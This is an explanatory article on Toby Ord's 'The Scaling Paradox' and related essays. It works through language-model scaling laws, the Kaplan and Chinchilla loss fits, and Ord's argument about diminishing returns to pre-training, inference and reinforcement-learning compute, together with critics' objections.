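# Toby Ord's "The Scaling Paradox" and diminishing returns to compute

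## What scaling laws measure and what Ord's essay says

*The Scaling Paradox* is an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord about what AI developers gain by building ever larger systems. It focuses on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and on the "scaling laws" that relate a model's quality to the resources used to build it. These laws inspired a very fast rise in spending, but Ord argues that they show extremely poor returns. Quality improves smoothly and predictably with more resources, but each further gain requires many times the resources used before.

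Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on safeguarding humanity's future. He has also advised Google DeepMind and the UN, according to the profile *Toby Ord* from Forethought, a research organisation with which he is affiliated. Forethought released *The Scaling Paradox* on 13 January 2025. Ord reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 January 2026, and in early February the Forum collected it with seven of his later essays as *The Scaling Series*. Those later essays apply the analysis to newer ways of using compute.

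### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a collection of web pages containing about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens, which is roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for successful answers, for instance to mathematics problems. Developers can also use more compute at inference, when people use the finished model, by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Ord compares extra training to giving employees more years to acquire skills, and extra inference to giving them more time for each task.

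The scaling laws at the centre of the essay concern pre-training and measure test loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The test loss is the average over all the tokens to be predicted. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69. At one in twenty it is 3.0, at one in a hundred it is 4.6, and at complete certainty it is zero. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

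Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 2 nats to about 7.

The narrow skill of predicting text matters partly because prediction and compression are the same problem. The better a system can predict a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* when he proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress for AI developers. Ord makes a similar point about compression and adds that text is versatile. Almost any intellectual challenge can be written down, as Alan Turing observed more than 60 years before the GPT models, so a single measure of how well a system produces human-like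 text covers a huge range of abilities.

The loss is an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Raschka also stresses that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

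The other half of a scaling law is the resource. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They estimate the total for a training run as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

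### Power laws and logarithmic returns

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Ord's essay deals with two types of relationship. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With logarithmic returns, each equal improvement requires multiplying the input by the same factor. Both involve diminishing returns in the cases Ord discusses, and which one a chart shows depends on its axes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A "log-x" chart uses a logarithmic axis only for the resource, while a "log-log" chart also uses one for the result.

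| | Power law | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Loss = k × C^−a | Score = b + m × log C |
| Ten times the compute | Multiplies the loss by a fixed factor below 1 | Adds a fixed number of points to the score |
| Compute needed for a better result | Grows as a power of 1/loss | Grows exponentially with the score |
| Ordinary axes | Curve that falls steeply, then flattens | Curve that rises steeply, then flattens |
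| Log-x axes | Falling curve that flattens | Straight rising line |
| Log-log axes | Straight falling line | Rising curve that flattens |

Suppose a developer raises compute tenfold, three times in a row. Under logarithmic returns, a test score might rise from 20% to 40%, then 60%, then 80%. Under a power law with an exponent of −0.05, a loss of 2.66 would fall to 2.37, then 2.11, then 1.88. Each loss is about 89% of the one before it, so the absolute gains get smaller.

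Ord's example of logarithmic returns is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot the model's accuracy on problems for elite high school mathematics students against compute. The compute axis is logarithmic and the points lie near straight lines, so a steady rise in accuracy took exponentially more compute. The scaling laws for loss, by contrast, are power laws or similar functions.

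### The fits of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two are not holding the model back:

- **Compute:** L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days.
- **Data:** L = (D₀/D)^0.095, where D₀ is about 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens.
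- **Parameters:** L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is about 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters.

L is the test loss in nats. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The law for compute assumes that the developer uses it optimally, on a model of the right size with enough data. The constants C₀, D₀ and N₀ depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine the returns. The loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, to data to the power −0.095 and to parameters to the power −0.076. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, doubling the data by 6.4%, and doubling the parameters by 5.1%.

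The trend for compute held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end, but noted that it would have to flatten at some point. A pure power law approaches a loss of zero, which would mean perfect prediction, and no predictor can know for certain how a sentence that starts "I really like" will continue. Later researchers therefore added a constant to the formula, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes. The constant is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute and data.

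The best-known fit of this kind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. People usually call it "Chinchilla", after the model that the team built to test it. From more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, they obtained

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and

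- **E = 1.69** is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face.
- **A/N^α**, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- **B/D^β**, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

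A and B set the size of the two reducible terms, while α and β set how quickly those terms shrink. Because of E, the curve levels off on log-log axes as the loss approaches 1.69, instead of remaining a straight line.

The formula also helps show how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little data. Chinchilla used the same compute budget on 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla also beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

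This overturned the 2020 study's advice on how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend making each a little over three times larger. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The 2020 team used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 training tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this is best only for minimising the loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on far more text.

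Both sets of constants are empirical estimates rather than laws of nature. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to small runs, predicted the loss of large runs poorly, and that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### The essay's thesis

Ord begins with the reasons to be impressed by scaling, and he accepts that it worked as a strategy. Before the 2020s most AI researchers were looking for better architectures, and the idea that scale alone could produce the range of abilities needed for intelligent thought was unfashionable. Then GPT-3 wrote visibly better text than the much smaller GPT-2 and showed signs of capturing concepts that GPT-2 could not. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 study who now runs Anthropic, have both said that the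 scaling laws led them to build ever larger models.

Ord objects to how much compute each improvement requires. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord remarks that in any other part of life, people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would normally take a continuing need for such multiples as proof that things were going badly. He calculates from the scaling exponent published in 2020 that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, and he judges the Chinchilla curve to be, if anything, worse.

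So is AI scaling impressive or poor? Ord thinks it depends on what one is assessing, and he closes with three observations.

Ord distinguishes progress per year from progress per unit of resource. AI has improved rapidly, and he calls it an amazing logistical achievement that the leading companies could quadruple their infrastructure every year. But he counts that growth as a cost, and he thinks progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures.

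Ord also calls the scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". People often cite the fact that the laws have held for a long time and over an enormous range as good news about scaling. Ord was blunter in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he said that the relationship does hold over many orders of magnitude but is "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

Measures such as the loss scale very poorly with resources, but Ord allows that AI's effects in the world may scale much better. A small gain in measured quality could bring a large gain in revenue. If revenue rose faster than spending, one would expect a handful of companies to invest as much as they could, and profits from each generation of models might pay for the next until power, chips or data ran short. Ord explains the enthusiasm of Sutskever and Amodei in the same way. They saw that a big company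 could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and that this might be a good deal if it led to systems that could do more than half of all human labour. Another reason the companies push on, according to Ord, is the hope that AI systems will become good enough to find improvements to AI themselves.

Ord is pessimistic about present methods, but he ends by suggesting that AI capabilities might jump if someone found a far more efficient way of learning. Such ways must exist, because a human mind reaches general intelligence without reading an entire internet's worth of text. Ord suggests that the data centres companies built for today's inefficient methods would be ready for the new one.

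## How Ord gets from a loss curve to poor returns, and the objections

### The 20th power

In the essay that Forethought released, Ord starts from the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050. Because a lower loss is better, he turns the measure upside down and defines accuracy, a, as 1/loss. Halving the loss then counts as doubling the accuracy, and the minus sign disappears:

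a ∝ C^0.050 = C^(1/20), so C = k × a^20

where k is a constant. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord reads the same figure off the 2020 chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 nats as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. The same step gives roughly an 11th power for data and a 13th for parameters, so halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters.

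This is hard to see on the chart. The plotting software stretched both logarithmic axes so that the line runs from one corner to the other, and Ord points out that the slope on the page is therefore uninformative. If the axes had equal scales, the line would be nearly flat.

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Ord puts the increase in compute at 70 times for each of the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each step therefore cuts the loss by about 19%, and the two together cut it by about 35%.

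The algebra is right, but the fit may not hold at that much compute. The fall from 6 to 3 nats ended at about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, several hundred times less than GPT-2 used. At GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.43 nats, which is below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated. The two teams used different text and tokens, so the comparison is loose. But Kaplan and colleagues also expected their fit to break down, because compute-efficient training adds data so slowly that their law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows. They put the start of this conflict at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is between the compute used for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the 19% is a reasonable estimate for the first of Ord's two steps and a doubtful one for the second.

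### Exponential and polynomial costs

The essay claims that the compute required grows exponentially with the score on o1's mathematics benchmark. For the loss, the compute required grows polynomially, though as a very high power of the accuracy.

Summaries tend to merge the two. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the scaling laws in general as logarithmic. Ord's own short version, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, is that all kinds of compute scaling make steady gains from "exponentially increasing inputs". For a power law, this is true only if "steady" means equal percentage gains, and in that sense it is true of every power law, even one with high returns. For example, if each doubling of compute halved the loss, steady 50% reductions would still require exponentially increasing compute.

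With an exponent this small, a power law and an exponential are also hard to tell apart over a short range. Starting from 3 nats, three tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, which would look almost like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. The difference is clearer over a longer range. If the required compute grew exponentially with accuracy, and doubling accuracy from 1/6 to 1/3 still took a million times the compute, the next doubling would take a trillion times as much, rather than the further million times required by the power law.

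Ord compares both curves with problems in computer science, where people roughly treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow polynomially and intractable if they grow exponentially. He associates exponential growth with brute force, which means trying every possible solution in turn. He sees little merit in the loss curve being polynomial, since the powers that computer scientists encounter are rarely higher than 3.

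This conveys how steep the curves are, but complexity theory measures how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. A scaling law describes how the quality of the answer changes with compute while the task stays the same. Estimation by random sampling is a closer comparison. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the number of digits, yet scientists use the method all the time because they need only a few digits. A developer likewise buys only enough compute to cover a finite part of the curve, and o1's accuracy can't exceed 100%.

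Whether the required compute grows polynomially or exponentially also depends on the unit of quality. If we scored the same models by the logarithm of 1/loss, compute would rise exponentially with quality instead of as Ord's 20th power. So we can't tell from the curve whether language modelling is tractable until someone justifies a unit of quality.

### Whether 1/loss is the right yardstick

Ord's unit, 1/loss, has a natural meaning. A model's loss determines how many bits it needs to store a text, so 1/loss is proportional to the compression ratio, and doubling 1/loss halves the space the text takes up.

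But the loss is already a logarithm, so other units give very different impressions. Going from 6 to 3 nats cuts the perplexity from about 403 to 20, which sounds much better than "twice as accurate". Here is what ten times the compute buys under the 2020 law, starting from 3 nats:

| Yardstick | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 nats | 2.67 nats | 11% lower |
| 1/loss | 0.333 | 0.374 | 12% higher |
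| Perplexity | 20.1 | 14.5 | 28% lower |
| Probability of a whole 100-token passage | e^−300 | e^−267 | About 10¹⁴ times higher |

Returns to compute still diminish when progress is measured by perplexity instead of loss. Halving the perplexity takes about 12 times the compute from a loss of 6 nats, 190 times from 3 nats and 660 times from 2.5 nats, so scaling looks less efficient as the loss falls. But Ord's factor of a million depends on his choice to measure progress by loss.

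None of these numbers measures usefulness. A model that chooses among 14 tokens instead of 20 may or may not be able to fix a bug. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide qualitative changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the technologies behind it. In January 2025, davidmanheim replied to Ord on LessWrong, in *davidmanheim's shortform*, that intelligence has no natural scale, and wondered whether the "paradox" had any content. A commenter there asked what loss would correspond to innovative research in neuroscience, and how anyone could know before reaching it.

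Ord had already conceded that real-world impact may scale much better than the standard metrics, so the objection narrows the essay's claim without refuting it. The 20th power describes only returns in prediction, so claims about returns in value need separate evidence. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* asked whether there is any evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

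### The floor under the loss

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results suggest even poorer returns, if anything. Hoffmann and colleagues' curve of loss against compute bends on log-log axes, so each improvement takes more compute than a power law would require.

An irreducible loss produces the same bend. Suppose that

L = E + K × C^−γ

where E is the floor and K and γ are constants. The part above the floor is a perfect power law, and a log-log chart of L − E would be straight. A chart of L itself has a slope of −γ × (L − E)/L, which flattens towards zero as the loss approaches E. A bend in the total loss is therefore no sign that models are getting worse at learning what remains to be learned.

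Some of the loss is clearly irreducible. davidmanheim mentions typos, the choice between synonyms, and a published book of random numbers that is probably in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that distance from this noise floor would be a more meaningful metric, and that even a small decrease in that distance might be a significant gain in quality.

If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, both reducible terms of the Chinchilla formula fall in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is compute and γ = αβ/(α + β). The printed exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give γ ≈ 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ), or about 90, times as much compute.

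In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked those printed values by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitting the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably worsened the fit, and that the original team's optimiser had stopped too early, which that team confirmed. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. Unlike the original formula, it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla.

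Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive γ = 1/6 from theory. They report that, once they allow for a floor, this value matches both the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Farseer, a separately trained family of models. That supports the floor as the explanation of the bend, though Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that small and large models led to different projections, and left the reason open.

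The exponents imply the following, by calculation:

| Fit | γ | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | From 70× | Compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.154 | 30% | 48% | 91× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.155 | 30% | 48% | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 34% | 53% | 49× |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 32% | 51% | 64× |

On this measure, a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 removes about half of the loss that more scaling could ever remove. Returns still diminish, but halving this loss takes only 50 to 90 times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it takes a million times the compute to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining". That is true of the total loss under the 2020 law, but not of the error that training can still remove.

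The floor also supports Ord's argument, however. With E at 1.69, no amount of compute can halve a total loss already below 3.38 nats, and Chinchilla's was about 1.94. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%. The same percentage cut to Chinchilla's loss would take roughly 270,000 times the compute under the printed formula, and it is impossible under the refitted one because the result would be below that formula's floor. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss lowers the total only from 1.94 to 1.81 nats and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1.

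Ord is right that the total loss scales worse than a power law, but much of this reflects the text, as his critics say. Measuring from the floor is also uncertain, because nobody has observed the floor. Chinchilla is 0.25 nats above it under the original constants and 0.16 above it under the refitted ones, with a standard error of 0.03 on the floor alone. Any estimate of the share of reducible loss that a model has removed is therefore uncertain too.

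### How firm the fitted exponents are

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by its descriptions of the models. They refitted the formula with three different parameter counts and found no meaningful change. They then deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor barely changed the exponents, but adding or subtracting a constant gave values of α from 0.199 to 0.481, and of the floor from 1.57 to 1.90. If β stays at its refitted value, halving the reducible loss would take between about 28 and 220 times as much compute across that range of α.

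An additive error of this kind can easily arise because researchers disagree about whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. These parameters make up a large share of a small model but very little of a big one. Counting them differently is part of the reason the 2020 and 2022 studies reached different results.

Leaving out the floor has a similar effect. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that it can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. This is a direct problem for the exponent of 0.050 behind Ord's 20th power, which comes from a formula without a floor. They also say the Chinchilla formula often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. They prefer to let a small neural network learn the relation between size, data and loss.

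*Skaling* (2026) keeps an explicit formula but makes the effects of model size and data depend on each other, as the 2020 study did. When fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the Farseer runs, its formula had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant predictions. With the full set of runs, that advantage nearly vanished. Forecasts far beyond the data therefore depend heavily on which formula and runs are used, and the figures of 50 to 90 are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

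### Why the exponents are small

Hoffmann and colleagues offer a possible benchmark for good scaling. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about 1/2 for both parameters and data. With those values, γ would be 1/4, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute. The measured exponents are well below 1/2, and the team urged future work to raise them.

Liu and Gore doubt that ordinary improvements can. They trace the exponents to general features of today's models:

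- **Training time:** the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, makes the learning signal fade as predictions become confident. The loss then falls as the cube root of training time, and in practice of data.
- **Width:** a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. The resulting error falls in inverse proportion to width.
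- **Depth:** successive layers make similar small corrections and average out each other's errors, so this part of the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. If a developer scales width and depth together, the last two effects combine to make loss inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. Dividing compute evenly between parameters and data then gives the exponent of 1/6. On this account, better data or architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents, unless someone finds a method outside the current class.

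Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, are more hopeful. They analyse kernel regression, a simpler and better understood way of learning, and extend the result to language models under further assumptions. Their exponent for data is 2s/(2s + ρ), where s describes how smooth the function being learned is and ρ how redundant the data are. For s = 1/4, reducing ρ from 1 to 1/2 raises the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, so halving the excess error takes four times as much data instead of eight. If this carries over to real language models, less redundant representations of data could make returns diminish more slowly.

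Barkeshli and colleagues ran experiments that fit neither theory neatly. They trained small models to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 points whose links contained no power laws. Power-law scaling appeared anyway, which counts against the idea that the pattern must come from the data. The exponent for parameters was about 1.03, so doubling the model roughly halved the reducible loss. The exponent changed as they moved from random walks towards real language, which is evidence against the idea that exponents are the same for every kind of data.

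davidmanheim suspects that slow returns are partly built into the task. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: a text that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. Essays, code and proofs can have the same feature, because people often write the beginning after they know the end. This shows that some predictions are expensive for any learner. It doesn't show that they account for the exponents measured on ordinary text, and it leaves open how much of the inefficiency belongs to language and how much to the way present models learn it.

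## How the argument extends to inference and reinforcement learning

### Straight lines on a log-x chart

Forethought released Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) eight days after *The Scaling Paradox*. It covers inference and the log-x charts OpenAI used to present o1. Ord contrasts these with the chart of Moore's law, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line on the Moore's law chart understates how fast the result grows, while a straight line on a log-x chart hides how fast the cost grows.

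Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 per problem, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. These points form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis. On a linear cost axis ten centimetres long, the first two points would fall within the first centimetre, and the rise from 50% to 80% would take up the other nine.

Ord compares o1 with the brute-force approach in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and took the best solution. Their curves also look nearly straight on log-x axes between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, because otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop, but he thinks OpenAI's charts provide little evidence either way.

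Ord is just as cautious about o3, the next model. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find very simple, the released versions of o1 scored 25% to 32%. About three months later, OpenAI showed a version of o3 that scored up to 88%. That run used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 run and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned this o3 for the benchmark, and nobody had tested the two models at the same cost.

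Ord assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap takes five years to close, so he took the score as an indication of what would be affordable in 2030. In April, Ord (2025) reported that the cost estimate for the cheaper o3 run had risen from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and he presumed that the expensive run had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. The tenfold increase would add about 20 months to the five years.

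Ord considers it welcome but modest progress to shift the whole curve of score against compute to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor, because the compute required still grows exponentially. He would be more impressed by a curve that is steeper or levels off at a higher score. His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. The compute required still rises exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent halves, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same compute. Ord also points to a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human experts gain more from extra time on machine-learning research tasks than any of the models do.

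### Paying for every answer

A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time a user asks a question. In the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord explained that the inference cost grows with the number of users, how much each one uses the model, and how long the model stays in service. A larger market therefore doesn't reduce the inference cost of each answer. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, customers must pay 100 times as much unless compute gets cheaper first.

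Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, so Ord reasoned that a thousandfold increase in inference would cost each of them $1,000 a day. He put the realistic limit in the near future at about $10 a day, or perhaps $30 if people came to spend as much on AI as on a car. Once spending reached that limit, inference per query could grow only as fast as efficiency improved, which he estimated at about a factor of three per year.

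One commenter replied that customers would happily pay more for a model that can complete longer tasks, because it is worth more to them. Ord thought this might be true of some industrial uses, such as coding, though he was sceptical even there. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the related possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. The cost of such a query also wouldn't recur, because once someone has a proof, nobody needs to pay to find it again.

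The research organisation Epoch AI disputes how long the burden of inference costs lasts. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

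The two sides disagree less than they seem to. At Ord's rate, it takes six years before a thousand times as much inference can be bought for today's price. At Epoch AI's rate, it takes three to four. Both rates imply that the best results are expensive when they first appear and that most users get them some years later.

### What reinforcement learning adds by itself

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to avoid this problem, because a company pays for it during training. Ord tested that idea in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the base model for Sonnet 3.7.

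Ord plots the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it generates and draws a line through the points. The base model falls slightly below the line. The vertical gap is how much RL improves the score when both models generate the same number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement comes from generating more of them.

| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
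|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model benefited from chains of thought up to 30 times as long, with each answer costing 30 times as much. Ord concedes that the straight line exaggerates the split for OTIS Mock AIME, where the base model scored near zero, but longer chains still contributed more under every curve he tried.

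The 28 points needed both the training and the extra tokens, because the base model had not learned to use such long chains. These shares therefore don't mean that Anthropic could have had most of the gain without RL. Ord agrees that RL "unlocked" the longer chains, but he claims that a company that pays for the training must then also pay for the longer answers.

Replying to *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that public comparisons like Ord's mix the effects of changes to the base model, the later training and the test settings. Ord had anticipated part of this objection, noting that if Sonnet 3.7 also benefited from improvements unrelated to RL, his method overestimates the gains from RL, and correcting the error would strengthen his conclusion. But the evidence still comes from one pair of models.

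The same commenter argued that inference need not remain a recurring cost. A company can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. Epoch AI makes a similar point about training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. How long users keep paying for lengthy reasoning depends on how much ability the newly trained models retain, which can't be determined from a single generation of models.

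### The exchange rate between kinds of compute

Ord had already given a reason to expect little from RL in his September 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Pre-training compares a model's prediction with the real text at every token, which provides about three bits of information per token late in training. RL on tasks with checkable answers scores only whether a whole chain of thought succeeded, which provides at most one bit. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that is 30,000 times less information per token. Overall, Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. He adds that some bits are more useful than others, since knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

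*How Well Does RL Scale?*, published a month later, quantifies the returns. In OpenAI's two o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart for o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 percentage points through inference and 15 or 16 through RL.

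To convert between them, let I be the factor by which a developer multiplies inference and R the factor for RL. Equal gains require

30 × log₁₀ I = 15 × log₁₀ R, so R = I²

To compare pre-training with inference, Ord relies on two earlier estimates that multiplying training compute by 100 improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by 1,000. If pre-training compute grows by a factor of T, the equivalent factors are I = T^1.5 for inference and R = T³ for RL. Ord takes each GPT generation to use about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before, so matching one such step would require 100^1.5 = 1,000 times the inference compute or 100³ = 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

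| Pre-training | Inference | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6× | 10× | 100× |
| 22× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Scaling up RL nonetheless added little to the total cost of training at first, because companies had used so little of it. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total cost rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A launch chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity in July 2025. Another millionfold increase from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

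In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint dated a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase. He also changed his closing claim that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence, saying instead that they may be losing it.

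Critics have questioned both the slope and its explanation. Epoch AI objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. The preprint partly addresses this with a labelled version of the o1 charts, which confirms the hundredfold range, but there are still few points. Epoch AI also cites a study in which a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales. A Forum commenter pointed to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Khatri and colleagues measured RL scaling directly. According to the commenter, simple methods hit hard ceilings, while their own recipe, ScaleRL, improved predictably with compute.

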